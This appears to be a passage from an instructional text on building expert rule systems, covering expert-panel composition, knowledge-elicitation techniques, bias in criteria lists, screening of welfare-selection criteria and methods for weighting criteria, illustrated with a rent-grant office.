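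In *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005) studied the 16 groups from this programme that met in person and found no significant difference in disagreement between mixed groups and groups of GPs only. The level of agreement within a panel is therefore a poor test of whether it has the right members.

### Expertise and interest in the same person

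Surgeons may favour surgery because they know best whom it helps, or because they earn their living from it. Comparisons between professions cannot separate these explanations, since surgeons have both the knowledge and the financial interest. Similarly, clinicians who criticise the criteria that others will use to judge them may be protecting their own interests, or they may know where the criteria fail.

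A company may also pay the panellists. In *Appropriateness of Ketoanalogues of Amino Acids, Calcium Citrate, and Inulin Supplementation for CKD Management* (2024), a study of supplements for kidney patients, the organisers recruited panellists through professional contacts and referrals, and the company Laboratorios Columbia Comercial paid them for their time. The payment doesn't show that anyone changed a rating, but people deciding whether to rely on the resulting rules need to know about it.

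Fitch and colleagues list absence of conflicts of interest among the main criteria for choosing panellists. Taken literally, this would exclude heart surgeons from a panel on heart surgery, yet the examples in their manual include them. A workable compromise is to exclude people with a direct financial stake in a particular answer, and to balance those whose interest comes from their profession with panellists who don't share it.

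### Why more of the same experts help little

Adding experts removes random error quickly only if their errors are independent. People who share a training, an employer and a set of memorable cases tend to err together. Let each expert's error have variance σ², and let any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum of n errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's average:

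σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

When ρ = 0, this equals σ²/n, the variance for independent experts. When ρ = 0.5, the average of five experts has a variance of 0.60σ² and the average of 20 has 0.525σ², so fifteen more interviews reduce the variance by only 0.075σ². Adding still more experts cannot bring it below 0.5σ². Nor does adding experts reduce a bias they all share, such as the caseworkers' overestimate of the risk of eviction.

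Adding a second profession can help more than enlarging the panel. If a panel has three experts from each of two professions, with a correlation of 0.5 within each profession and 0.1 between professions, the variance of their average is about 0.38σ², where σ² is the variance for a single expert. No number of experts from one profession could bring it that low. These correlations are invented, and the RAND/UCLA method uses medians instead of averages, but the same reasoning applies.

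The reef study fits this pattern. Hemming and colleagues pooled the answers of all 58 people who completed both rounds, and the result was no more accurate than that of the typical group of five to nine.

### Whether diversity costs competence

A mixed panel is not automatically more accurate, and giving seats to people who know less may make a panel worse. The English research programme offers some support for this objection. The groups' judgements agreed with the published research in 51% of 192 scenarios, and groups consisting only of GPs agreed with it more often than mixed groups did. Clinicians sometimes have good reasons to depart from published research, but it is the nearest thing to an external standard in these experiments.

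The correlation formula shows how much competence a panel can afford to trade. Suppose that the second profession's errors are larger, with a standard deviation k times that of the first. The three-and-three panel then has a variance of

σ²(6 + 6k² + 1.8k)/36

A panel of six experts from the better profession has a variance of 0.583σ². The mixed panel does better as long as k is below about 1.44, which allows the newcomers' typical error to be 40% larger, but it would do worse if their error were twice as large.

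That calculation assumes neither profession is biased. If one overstates a risk by 0.2 and the other understates it by 0.1, an equal mix overstates it by 0.05. If both overstate it, the mix's error falls between theirs, which is worse than using the less biased profession alone. A diverse panel therefore helps when its members have different sources of information or different reasons to err, which different job titles don't guarantee.

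The office can avoid much of the conflict by asking each member only about what they know. A debt adviser can estimate how many tenants catch up with their rent, and a court clerk can estimate how often landlords obtain an eviction order. Averaging the clerk's guess about household budgets with the adviser's treats the two members equally but adds noise to the estimate.

### A procedure for filling the seats

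The safest place to start is with the knowledge the rules require, before anyone mentions names. The organisers can list it in a matrix and mark what each candidate knows at first hand. For the rent office, it might look like this:

| Knowledge needed | Caseworkers | Debt adviser | Court clerk | Self-employed former applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How applications go wrong | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
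| How tenants catch up with arrears | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| When landlords obtain an eviction order | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| How people without an employer prove lost income | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| How serious illness affects a household's debts | No | Partly | No | No |

The last row shows that the panel still needs someone who knows about illness, such as a hospital social worker. A fifth caseworker would add no missing knowledge. Tomas lost his grant because a criterion was missing, and a hospital social worker might have raised it. A row with only one "yes" is also a warning, because nobody else on the panel could check that person's answer.

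The next step is open nomination, for which Fitch and colleagues advise asking several sources, including professional societies, universities and individuals, and reviewing each candidate's record. They also suggest avoiding highly domineering people, who can sway a discussion. Their first criterion is acknowledged leadership in the field, but the workshops on status give little reason to rank candidates by leadership once they meet a basic standard of knowledge. The second question from the reef study, about people whom nobody would call an expert, is an easy way to widen the field. The organisers should also invite a few extra people, since 18 of the 76 participants in that study withdrew between rounds.

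Candidates should declare their interests before the selection. A useful form covers income, employer, public positions on the subject, and whether the finished rules will apply to the candidate's own work. After the ratings are collected, the organisers can use the declarations to check whether a rule depends on people with a stake in it. Suppose the two people who gave an 8 in the first worked example perform the procedure for a living. Without them the ratings are 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 9, and the median drops from 7 to 6. The drop shows that the rule depends on those two people and needs other evidence, although their ratings may still be right.

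Separating roles prevents one person from shaping both the questions and the answers. For *Consensus on early detection of disease progression in patients with multiple sclerosis* (2022), three experts drafted the statements and were also among the 15 who rated them. Drafters decide which possibilities the panel considers, and they may be reluctant to reject their own wording. In the rent office, the knowledge engineer could draft the questions from interviews, the experts could answer them, and a facilitator with no stake in the result could run the meeting.

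People affected by the rules should take part when a rule expresses a value, such as how much weight to give a child in the home relative to a lost job. Giving experts a summary of what those people want may not be enough. In *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness of spinal manipulation*, researchers reconvened two panels, showed them data on patients' preferences and on costs, and asked them to rate the treatments again. The ratings barely changed. The data may have given the panellists no reason to change their minds, or they may have continued to rate the treatments on clinical grounds alone.

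Tenants can join the panel or form a separate group that considers only the values. A separate group makes it clear that their priorities are not estimates of fact. The people responsible for the grants must still settle the priorities, because two or three tenants cannot speak for all applicants. Volunteers are also self-selected, so the office should ask whom it has missed, such as tenants who never applied because they found the form too difficult.

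## Eliciting the criteria and the rules

Once the panel is in place, the knowledge engineer has to find out which features of a case its members use and how those features lead to a decision. Most start with interviews, but these recover only what people can put into words. In the practical guide *Eliciting Expertise*, Shadbolt describes experts who make a valid decision and then give a spurious reason for it, and others who can only say that it was obviously right. He advises always combining interviews with other techniques. Some are natural, meaning that experts might explain or show their work that way anyway. Others are contrived tasks, such as sorting cards, that most experts have never done.

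### Interviews and real cases

In a structured interview, the expert first takes about ten minutes to outline the task, its possible outcomes, the factors that matter and the main rules. The knowledge engineer then goes through the rules one by one with a fixed set of questions. The engineer asks "Why would you do that?" to turn a statement into a rule, "Is that always the case?" to learn how generally the rule applies, and for an unusual case to find exceptions. One geologist explained that coarse crystals form when rock cools slowly deep underground, which gave the rule "if the grain size is large, then the rock is plutonic" (formed deep underground).

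A fixed list of questions limits the engineer's influence, but a badly worded question can still lead the expert. "Do you refuse people who leave out a bank statement?" suggests a rule the caseworker may never have used, while "What do you do when a file is incomplete?" lets her describe her own practice. Asking "why" can encourage rationalisation, because it presses the expert for a reason even when she has none. Wood and Ford (1993), in *Structuring Interviews with Experts During Knowledge Elicitation*, designed an interview to avoid oversimplifying complex concepts. The engineer first collects the expert's own terms, then asks how they relate, and only then asks about procedures, checking the answers throughout.

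In thinking aloud, which researchers call protocol analysis, the expert works through real case files instead of answering general questions. The expert says what comes to mind, and the engineer later extracts rules from the recording. A caseworker might say, "She's paid something every month, so the landlord will probably wait." From this, the engineer could extract the rule "if the tenant has made part payments, then lower the certainty of eviction", which the caseworker might never have mentioned in an interview.

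There is time for only a few cases, so the resulting rules tend to be narrow and to omit exceptions that those cases did not contain. Shadbolt therefore advises choosing representative cases. Talking can also disrupt the expert's work, just as trying to attend to every gear change disrupts driving. When it does, a colleague can comment instead, or the expert can comment on a recording afterwards, but either may cite considerations that played no part in the expert's actions.

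In the critical decision method, developed by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, the expert recounts a difficult case from memory. The engineer then goes back through it three times, first to establish the order of events, then to ask what the expert noticed at each decision, and finally to ask what would have happened if some detail had been different. A session takes about two hours. The method is good at producing rules for awkward situations, such as "if the landlord is selling the building, then treat the case as urgent after one missed payment".

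But availability bias is a danger here, because a rule drawn from a striking case may fit few others. Shadbolt has also seen busy experts merge several incidents into one and become confused when he asked for a timeline. Some experts never learn how their cases ended. A caseworker who refuses a grant may not hear whether the tenant was evicted, so she cannot judge from memory whether she was right.

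### Sorting, laddering and comparing

In card sorting, the expert gets a stack of cards with one concept or case on each, sorts them into piles, names the piles, and then sorts them again by some other feature. A geologist in Shadbolt's guide sorted 18 igneous rocks seven times, by grain size, colour, density and so on. The list of piles a rock ended up in gives a rule for recognising it. The rule for andesite has seven conditions, some of which are redundant because every fine-grained rock in this set formed at the surface.

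The table of piles is at least as useful for finding mistakes. Three of the rocks (dunite, lherzolite and peridotite) landed in the same pile all seven times, so the seven criteria do not distinguish them. The rent office could look for missing criteria in the same way. If a caseworker always puts Tomas in the same pile as a healthy tenant whom she would treat differently, the engineer can ask her how the two differ, and she will probably mention his illness.

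The table also lists rhyolite as a coarse-grained rock that formed at the surface, which contradicts the rule from the interview. Rhyolite is normally fine-grained, so the entry is probably a mistake, but an engineer who had used only one of the two techniques would have had no reason to check it.

Experts who sort cards may oversimplify to make the piles neat, or change what a category means halfway through. Shadbolt recommends recording the session, because experts often mention exceptions aloud while they sort.

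Laddering builds a tree of concepts. The engineer asks for examples of a class, then for alternatives to an example, then for the key difference between two of them. Asking "What kinds of lost income are there?" might produce dismissal, the end of a contract, shorter hours and a self-employed person no longer getting orders. The last example would have covered the decorator who has no letter of dismissal, and it gives the rule "if a self-employed tenant's orders have stopped, then count this as a lost job".

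A tree gives each item only one place, which tempts the expert and the engineer to leave out what does not fit. In Shadbolt's sample session, the expert begins to explain how to examine a rock called dacite, but the engineer interrupts to ask for its grain size. The expert answers "medium grained", but the card sort in the same guide puts dacite among the fine-grained rocks.

To build a repertory grid, the expert looks at three cases, says how two of them are alike and differ from the third, and then rates all the cases on that distinction. Comparing Vera, Tomas and a third tenant might bring up "has relatives who can lend money", a criterion nobody had listed. The ratings then suggest a cut-off for a rule. The danger is that the expert may name a difference that has never influenced a decision, because people can always find some difference between three cases.

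The choice of technique also depends on the expert's background. Shadbolt distinguishes academics, who feel obliged to present a consistent theory, from practitioners, who think in cases, and "samurai", whose expertise lies purely in performing the task. An academic asked for general rules will give a tidy set, but it may be tidier than the actual work, so it is useful to check the rules against real case files. A samurai tends to answer any question by doing the task, so the engineer may have to watch.

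### What the comparative trials found

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers at the University of Nottingham and their partners compared several of these techniques. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999) reviewed the series in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*. The main design covered igneous rocks, glacial features, flint tools and pottery. Each participant either gave an interview or thought aloud, and then either sorted cards or did laddering. The researchers rewrote the results as plain-English rules of the form "IF condition AND condition THEN action". They then divided the number of conditions by the minutes spent on the session and the rewriting.

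Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, used this design with eight experts in each of two fields and found thinking aloud the least efficient of the four techniques. It produced a lot of knowledge, some of it hard to get by other means, but took a long time. Card sorting and laddering did well across the series and tended to bring out knowledge that the interviews and thinking aloud missed.

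Measuring conditions per minute probably makes the contrived techniques look more efficient than they are. The measure counts every condition, including the redundant ones that make card-sort rules so long. Cards and trees also produce material that is already in order, which saves rewriting time, but the calculation excludes the time needed to prepare the session. The measure also doesn't assess whether a rule is right.

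A better test of omissions is to compare what people mention with a complete answer. This is rarely possible with real experts, but the researchers could compare what 32 geology students mentioned with the standard used by the students' teachers. Each student's sessions covered only about 30% of that standard, although the group as a whole covered it well. The students made very few wrong identifications while thinking aloud, so they evidently knew more than the sessions brought out.

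If each person had an independent 30% chance of mentioning any given item, a panel of n people would miss 0.7ⁿ of the items on average, or 17% for five people and 6% for eight. A real panel will miss more, because colleagues tend to forget the same things. Even so, this is a strong argument against building a rule base from one interview with one expert.

Schweickert, Burton and colleagues (1987), in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, used a structured interview, card sorting and "twenty questions" to elicit an expert's knowledge of lighting for industrial inspection. In twenty questions, the expert tries to solve a problem by asking the engineer for information, and the engineer infers rules from the questions. The interview and twenty questions produced about the same number of rules, and card sorting produced fewer, but a smaller share of the rules from twenty questions could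 be used in the finished system. When the expert later reviewed the rules by post, she accepted similar proportions from all three techniques. Her approval shows that the engineers had understood her, but it doesn't show that she was right.

Research on software requirements, where analysts question future users about what a program should do, only partly agrees with the Nottingham findings. The review *Effectiveness of requirements elicitation techniques* (2006) concluded that interviews, preferably structured, were among the most effective techniques, and that card sorting and thinking aloud tended to do worse. It found no clear benefit from the analyst's experience. The results for card sorting may differ because finding out what users want is a different task from drawing out an expert's judgement. The evidence is also limited. *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on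 elicitation techniques* (Dieste and Juristo, 2011) took data from only 26 of the 564 publications it found, and could not combine them by meta-analysis, the usual statistical method for pooling studies.

*Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) reviewed earlier comparisons of elicitation techniques across several research traditions. Shadbolt cites the review for the idea that different techniques elicit different kinds of knowledge, but writes only that this "is alleged". The Nottingham results support a modest version of this idea. An interview followed by a sort or a ladder elicits more than either alone, and a few real files can show whether experts do what they say. Most of the trials concerned identification or diagnosis, so they are a weaker guide to rules about who deserves help.

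Software versions of the elicitation techniques did no better than pen and paper. In one experiment, introverts took longer to interview than extroverts but produced more rules, so an engineer on a tight schedule may cut short the most productive interviews.

Burton and colleagues put people who knew nothing about a subject through the same elicitation, and these participants built plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. A plausible rule base may therefore contain no expertise. The same caution applies to rules that a language model drafts, since it can write plausible rules for almost any field.

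### What a list leaves out

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people who review a finished list of criteria notice a gap, using diagrams of the reasons why a car fails to start. One group of experienced mechanics saw a diagram with seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". These mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group did the same using the diagram with three of the branches removed.

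The cars had not changed, so the second group should have put the failures from the missing branches under "all other problems". If the first group put 40 cars on those three branches and 5 under "all other problems", the second group should have put about 45 under "all other problems". Across the study, people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when it was split in two. An office that lists "lost a job" and "had hours cut" separately, but has a single line for illness, may therefore make loss of income look more important than it intended.

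Later researchers disagreed about why this happens. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to determine whether the missing causes do not come to mind, people are unsure which branch covers what, or they trust whoever drew the tree. The answer affects the remedy, since prompts and real files help experts who forget causes, but experts who trust the tree need to be told that the list is unfinished.

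The rent office can guard against both. Each expert writes a list before seeing anyone else's, and the engineer combines the lists without showing a draft of her own. The panel then looks at past decisions that the combined list cannot explain. If a caseworker paid a tenant whose listed features all pointed to refusal, she either made a mistake or used a criterion missing from the list, which is how the panel would find out about serious illness.

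### The six steps applied to one rule

Meyer, Booker and Bradshaw's program applies precautions like these throughout the elicitation. Suppose several caseworkers suspect that repeat applicants hide income and want a new rule: "If the tenant has received a grant in the past two years, then send the application for an extra check." The knowledge engineer could take the rule through the six steps as follows.

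1. *Anticipate the likely biases.* Two years ago a tenant won three grants with forged payslips, and the whole office remembers it. The manager has also complained about repeat applicants, so caseworkers may say what they think she wants to hear.
2. *Redesign the elicitation.* Instead of asking whether repeat applicants hide income, the engineer gives each caseworker the same 20 randomly drawn files in private. The files omit any earlier grants. She asks which ones need a check and why.
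3. *Make the experts aware.* Before they start, she explains how a vivid case can distort a general rule, and lets them practise on two files.
4. *Monitor for signs of bias.* She notes when someone brings up the forged payslips, appeals to what "everybody knows", or offers no exception to a rule.
5. *Adjust on the spot.* When the payslips come up, she asks for the last repeat applicant instead of the worst, and then for someone who had an honest reason to apply twice.
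6. *Analyse the answers afterwards.* Of the six caseworkers who dealt with the forger, five want the rule. Of the six who did not, one does.

That split suggests that the rule comes from one case. The files suggest a more useful criterion, because the caseworkers mostly picked out applications in which the stated income differed from the tax record. The office replaces the first rule with one that applies to every applicant: "if the stated income is more than €200 a month below the tax record, then send the application for an extra check".

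The last step works only when the experts differ in their exposure to the suspected cause. If all twelve had dealt with the forger, they might all have wanted the rule, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. The engineer would then need outside evidence, such as the results of random checks.

### Programs that challenge the expert

The engineer in this example has to notice every warning sign herself, and she may share the caseworkers' blind spots. Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, proposed giving part of the job to a critic, a program that checks what an expert enters and flags likely errors. Its developers first list the considerations a good answer requires, then study which ones competent people overlook. The program reminds the expert of points they know but have neglected and gives a short lesson on points they never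 learned.

Some of its messages, which Silverman and Wenig call influencers, give hints, examples or principles before an error occurs. Others, called debiasers, appear after an error and explain what seems to be wrong. In the rent office, before Rule 2 can be saved, an influencer might prompt the caseworker for an example of a tenant who missed two payments and kept the home. A debiaser would appear after the caseworker wrote the rule and point out that it has no exceptions.

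Their largest critic helped US Army staff at 17 sites write papers on whether to buy new equipment. The writers tended to focus on technical details and leave out criteria about how soldiers would use and maintain the equipment in the field. This resembles the problem of missing criteria in a rule base. The critic contained 1,500 rules, and its developers tried it with 27 experts and 93 students. They report that the influencers succeeded and that the experts needed fewer of them than the students.

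The other tests used simpler tasks:

| Task | Participants | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability problems that seem solvable by common sense | 145, from intermediate to expert in statistics | Influencers worked significantly better than debiasers at every skill level |
| Guessing the rule behind a string of numbers | 70 | People who got criticism before and during the task far outperformed those who got it only afterwards |
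| Placing antennas on a ship | 4 supervisors of designers | Criticism only at the end frustrated competent users |

In the number task, where confirmation bias is the main obstacle, Silverman and Wenig found no evidence that criticism after the task helped anyone. In the probability problems, late criticism became more useful as the problems got harder, because people did not notice the early hints.

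These results favour challenging an expert early, while the rule is still taking shape. But they are weak evidence that critics improve rule bases, because Silverman, his colleagues and his students both built and tested the critics, and the two largest differences come from puzzles with known answers. Different student teams wrote the critics in the probability study, so the comparison between strategies also reflects how well each team wrote its messages. A critic is also limited by what its developers thought to include. If they never thought of illness as a reason for rent arrears, the program will not prompt the expert to consider it.

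### A screen for each proposed criterion

Better elicitation produces more criteria, and some of them should not go into the rules. In 2023 Algorithm Audit convened five people in Rotterdam to advise on which features a city may use to select welfare recipients for re-examination. The panel consisted of a city alderman, two academics, an ombudsman and a researcher from another ombudsman's office, and its advice is not binding. They considered a machine-learning system that Rotterdam had used from 2017 to 2021, but El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues write in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023) that profiles made by experts carry similar risks and need a similar assessment of every criterion.

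The commission accepted six of the 17 features it judged: age, missed appointments, reminders to send in information, participation in a back-to-work scheme, type of household, and a rule that lowers benefits for people who share housing costs. It rejected the other eleven, including postcode, gender, low literacy, ADHD, visits to a psychologist, number of children, experience in a particular industry, assertiveness and professional appearance.

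There were several reasons for these choices. Postcode and low literacy can act as proxies for a person's origin. Officials cannot measure assertiveness objectively, even with a scoring protocol. The job market changes, so last year's figures on an industry may not hold this year. The commission also considered excluding every feature that people cannot change, but found the distinction hard to apply. Age is sometimes relevant even though people cannot change it. People can move house in principle, but often cannot in practice.

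The purpose of the selection matters as much as the feature. The commission assumed that selection would lead to a strict check, which recipients find stressful. If the city were offering help with paperwork, low literacy could be a good reason to contact someone. Similarly, the commission rejected the number of children as a ground for re-examination, but the rent office can give families extra points for children without contradicting that decision.

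These considerations and the errors described above suggest four questions to ask about any proposed criterion. The table applies them to a proposal that the rent office run extra checks on tenants who miss an appointment without notice. The figures are invented.

| Question | What the panel writes down | Answer for missed appointments |
|---|---|---|
| What is the reason? | How the feature is connected to what the rule is meant to find | Tenants who hide income may avoid a conversation about it |
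| What is the evidence? | Which cases support it, and how the office chose them | In 200 randomly drawn files, 5 of the 40 tenants who missed an appointment had understated their income (12.5%), against 8 of the other 160 (5%) |
| What are the counterexamples? | People who meet the condition but not the conclusion | 35 of the 40 had stated their income correctly. Some were in hospital, and others got the letter late |
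| Could it be a proxy? | Which groups meet the condition more often, and why | People with a serious illness, and people who read the language poorly |

The commission accepted missed appointments because they suggest that a person is not cooperating. That reason sounds convincing, but the difference in this sample could be due to chance, and the counterexamples show that the feature partly measures illness. Tomas might well miss an appointment. The office would do better to phone people who fail to appear, and to keep the feature out of the rules unless a larger random sample supports it.

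DUO's education criterion would have failed the second question because the auditors found no documented evidence for it. Confirmation bias may keep the people who proposed a criterion from finding counterexamples, so someone else on the panel should answer the third question, and people the rule would affect should help with the fourth.

Two criteria that each pass the screen can still form a proxy when combined. For example, age and household type may each be only weakly related to a person's origin, but young adults who live with several relatives may come mostly from one community. El Aazani and colleagues therefore include two expert checks in their scheme, one of the features before anyone builds a profile and one of the assembled profile. They also recommend changing the criteria from time to time and continuing to draw random samples, so that the same group does not come under suspicion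 year after year.

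## Setting the weights of the criteria

Once the panel has chosen its criteria, someone must decide how much each one counts. The rent office's caseworkers gave weights of 5, 3 and 2, but they would probably have given different numbers if the knowledge engineer had asked in another way.

### Five ways to ask

Suppose one caseworker, on reflection, considers the risk of eviction twice as important as children in the home and eight times as important as a lost job. Children in the home are then four times as important as a lost job. Scaled to add up to 1, her weights are 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13, or 0.615, 0.308 and 0.077. The engineer does not know her view and could use any of five common methods to find it.

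The psychologist Ward Edwards published the simple multi-attribute rating technique, or SMART, in 1977. The caseworker gives the least important criterion 10 points and rates the others upwards from there. If she gives a lost job 10, children 40 and eviction risk 80, the engineer divides each score by the total of 130 to get the weights above.

In swing weighting, the caseworker starts by imagining a tenant with the weakest possible claim, who faces no eviction, has no children and has kept their job. She decides which criterion would strengthen the claim most if it moved from its lowest level to its highest, and gives that change 100 points. She then gives the other changes points relative to that one.

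An expert answers a trade-off question by giving the point at which she considers two cases equally strong. For example, she might be asked how likely eviction would have to be for a tenant with a job and no children to have as strong a claim as a tenant who has children but faces no eviction. If she answers 0.5, and equal increases in probability matter equally to her, children carry half the weight of eviction risk. The criterion she adjusts must be able to take intermediate values, so it could not be "children in the home", which is either true or false.

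In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), she compares every pair of criteria on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). To get weights from her answers, the engineer can start by taking the geometric mean of each criterion's comparisons. Eviction risk scores 1 against itself, 2 against children and 8 against a lost job, which gives ∛16 = 2.52. Children get ∛(½ × 1 × 4) = 1.26 and a lost job gets ∛(⅛ × ¼ × 1) = 0.31. Dividing each mean by their total again gives weights of 0.615, 0.308 and 0.077.

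Jafar Rezaei, of Delft University of Technology, introduced the best-worst method in 2015. The expert uses the same nine-point scale but compares only the most important criterion ("best") with the others, and the others with the least important ("worst"). The caseworker's best-to-others answers are 1, 2 and 8, and her others-to-worst answers are 8, 4 and 1. These answers are consistent because 2 × 4 = 8, so one set of weights fits them all.

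If she had said 6 instead of 4 when comparing children with a lost job, no weights would fit, because 2 × 6 is 12. The linear version of the method then looks for the weights that make the largest of three gaps as small as possible:

|w₁ − 2w₂|, |w₁ − 8w₃| and |w₂ − 6w₃|

The solution is 0.600, 0.333 and 0.067, and the largest gap is 0.067. When the gap is large, the engineer should ask again. A gap of zero shows that the answers agree with each other, but they could still all be wrong.

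| Method | Consistent answers for eviction risk, children, lost job | Judgements needed for 10 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 80, 40, 10 | 9 |
| Swing | 100, 50, 12.5 | 9 |
| Trade-off | 1, 0.5, 0.125 | 9 |
| AHP | 2, 8 and 4 for the three pairs | 45 |
| Best-worst | 1, 2, 8 and 8, 4, 1 | 17 |

The counts come from formulas in *Best-Worst Method* (Rezaei, 2026). For n criteria, the first three methods need n − 1 questions, AHP needs n(n − 1)/2, and Rezaei's own best-worst method needs 2n − 3. With three criteria, AHP and best-worst use the same three questions, so an office with a list that short gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

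### The pull of the starting value

A caseworker who answered perfectly would get the same weights from all five methods. Anchoring distorts real answers. For example, a real caseworker might move only half the distance from the starting value to the score that would express her view. Because SMART and swing start from opposite ends, they can then give her different weights.

| Method | Starting value | Scores for eviction risk, children, lost job | Weights |
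|---|---|---|---|
| No anchoring | – | 80, 40, 10 | 0.615, 0.308, 0.077 |
| SMART | 10 | 45, 25, 10 | 0.563, 0.313, 0.125 |
| Swing | 100 | 100, 75, 56 | 0.432, 0.324, 0.243 |

Both methods make the weights more equal than the caseworker believes they should be, and swing does so more than SMART. If the office multiplies the weights by 10 and keeps its cut-off of 7, Vera scores 8.0 with the weights the caseworker believes in, 7.6 with the SMART weights and 6.7 with the swing weights, so she is refused the grant only with the swing weights.

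The same person can weight criteria quite differently under different elicitation methods. In an experiment by Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, one person scored three criteria 100, 90 and 70 with swing, and 40, 20 and 10 with SMART. The top criterion counts about 1.4 times as much as the bottom one with swing and four times as much with SMART.

That example comes from *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022), which tested the effect on 146 people in Tehran. Nearly all were students or graduates of management and industrial engineering who knew such methods. Each participant weighted cost, time, environmental friendliness and comfort for a choice between metro, taxi and two kinds of bus, using SMART, swing and best-worst in random order. The table gives the average weights for the 84 people who named the same most important and least important criteria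 with all three methods.

| Criterion | Swing | SMART | Best-worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.367 | 0.425 | 0.555 |
| Second | 0.292 | 0.304 | 0.240 |
| Third | 0.222 | 0.207 | 0.144 |
| Least important | 0.119 | 0.065 | 0.061 |

The gap between swing and SMART is large by the standards of psychology. Among the 108 people who had the same most and least important criteria in both methods, the weights differed on average by about 0.9 standard deviations of the individual differences for the most important criterion and 1.1 for the least important. Best-worst gave the most important criterion far more weight than either method did. SMART and best-worst did not differ significantly in the weight they gave the least important criterion.

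Rezaei and colleagues conclude that best-worst weights should be the least biased. They reason that SMART and swing both give too little weight to important criteria, while people using best-worst answer from both a high and a low reference point, so the opposing biases cancel out. An earlier experiment by Rezaei supports the claim about SMART and swing. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, so the right answers were known, and with both methods they overstated the small quantities and understated the large ones.

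The second half is weaker. Nobody knows what the Tehran participants' true weights were, so steeper weights could be closer to the truth or could overshoot it, a point conceded in the study. The nine-point scale may itself make the weights steeper. It labels 3 as "moderate importance", but the formula treats a 3 as three times the weight, which someone who means "somewhat more important" may not intend. Rezaei also invented the method, so a replication by people with no stake in it would be valuable.

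The study's proof that SMART must give steeper weights than swing also has a gap. It assumes that people who start from 10 understate the most important criterion less than any other, but someone who adjusts too little from 10 would understate it more than any other, as the caseworker did. The halfway example produces the same order as the experiment even without that assumption, but a person who barely moved from 10 could get flatter weights from SMART than from swing.

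The analysis left out 38 of the 146 participants, whose most or least important criterion differed between SMART and swing. These participants may matter more to a rent office than the average weights do. Their rankings would not have changed if the methods had only rescaled a stable opinion. Some may have responded to differences in the wording of the questions, and others may have had no settled view to report.

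### Reference points in trade-off questions

A person answering a trade-off question still starts from some value, even though it isn't a score of 10 or 100. When the caseworker raises the probability of eviction from zero until it matches the claim of a family with children, she may stop too early and say 0.4 instead of 0.5. With her other answer unchanged, the weights become 0.656, 0.262 and 0.082, so the middle criterion loses weight and the other two gain. If she used the least important criterion as the target instead, stopping early would have the opposite effect.

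Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, looked for this pattern in the answers of 336 people recruited online from six European countries. The participants imagined choosing a flat by its rent and its distance to work and to the shops. Each made three trade-offs, from which the researchers calculated weights in three ways.

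| Criterion | Trade-offs against the most important criterion | Trade-offs against the least important criterion | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

One participant's answers show where the differences come from. This person valued the nearest shops a quarter as much as the lowest rent and half as much as the shortest commute. These answers imply that the commute was worth half as much as the rent, but when comparing those two directly, the person put the ratio at about 0.42. The commute's weight was therefore 0.250 when calculated from the comparisons with rent and 0.286 when calculated from the comparisons with shops.

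The average shifts were in the predicted direction but small. By the study's test statistics, the choice of procedure accounted for 1% to 3% of the variation in weights. The effect on some individuals was much larger, up to 0.655 for the middle criterion.

Random error could also produce part of the pattern. Suppose a person's true weights are in the ratio 8 : 4 : 1. When asked what fraction of the middle criterion matches the whole of the least important one, this person should say 0.25 but mistakenly says 0.15 or 0.35. The middle criterion then appears to be 6.7 or 2.9 times as important as the last one. The average of the two is 4.8 instead of 4, and the middle criterion's average weight rises from 0.308 to 0.333. The anchoring hypothesis predicts this same shift, although no anchoring is involved here.

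Sun and colleagues also conclude that combining both sets of trade-offs reduces the bias. However, their combined weights come from the same three answers as the other two sets of weights, and with three criteria the formula places them between those two sets or equal to one of them, whatever caused the two to disagree. The compromise may still be sensible, as averaging two doubtful measurements is, but the experiment does not show that it is closer to what people want.

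In a simulation with five invented flats, the two one-sided procedures produced similar but far from identical rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.69. An office that ranks applicants would therefore get noticeably different rankings depending on the procedure, even where the average weights are similar.

### Points for the levels of a criterion

Many criteria have more than two levels, and the expert must say how the points rise from one level to the next. Four missed payments may be twice as urgent as two, or only slightly more urgent. Decision analysts call the resulting curve a value function. To draw it, an analyst can ask the expert for the midpoint in value, for example the rent at which a drop from €1,500 to that figure is worth as much as a further drop to €700.

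The engineer usually suggests a starting figure. In *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (2025), Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei asked 320 people such questions about rent and commuting distance. They randomly assigned the participants to five groups, which saw low suggestions (€860, then €1,020), high ones (€1,340, then €1,180), a low one followed by a high one, a high one followed by a low one, or none. The table gives the average midpoint on a scale from the lowest value (0) to the highest (1).

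| Suggested figures | Rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| High | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The low and high groups differ by 0.59 standard deviations for rent and 0.42 for the commute, which are medium-sized effects. The difference for rent amounts to about €56 on the full range of rents.

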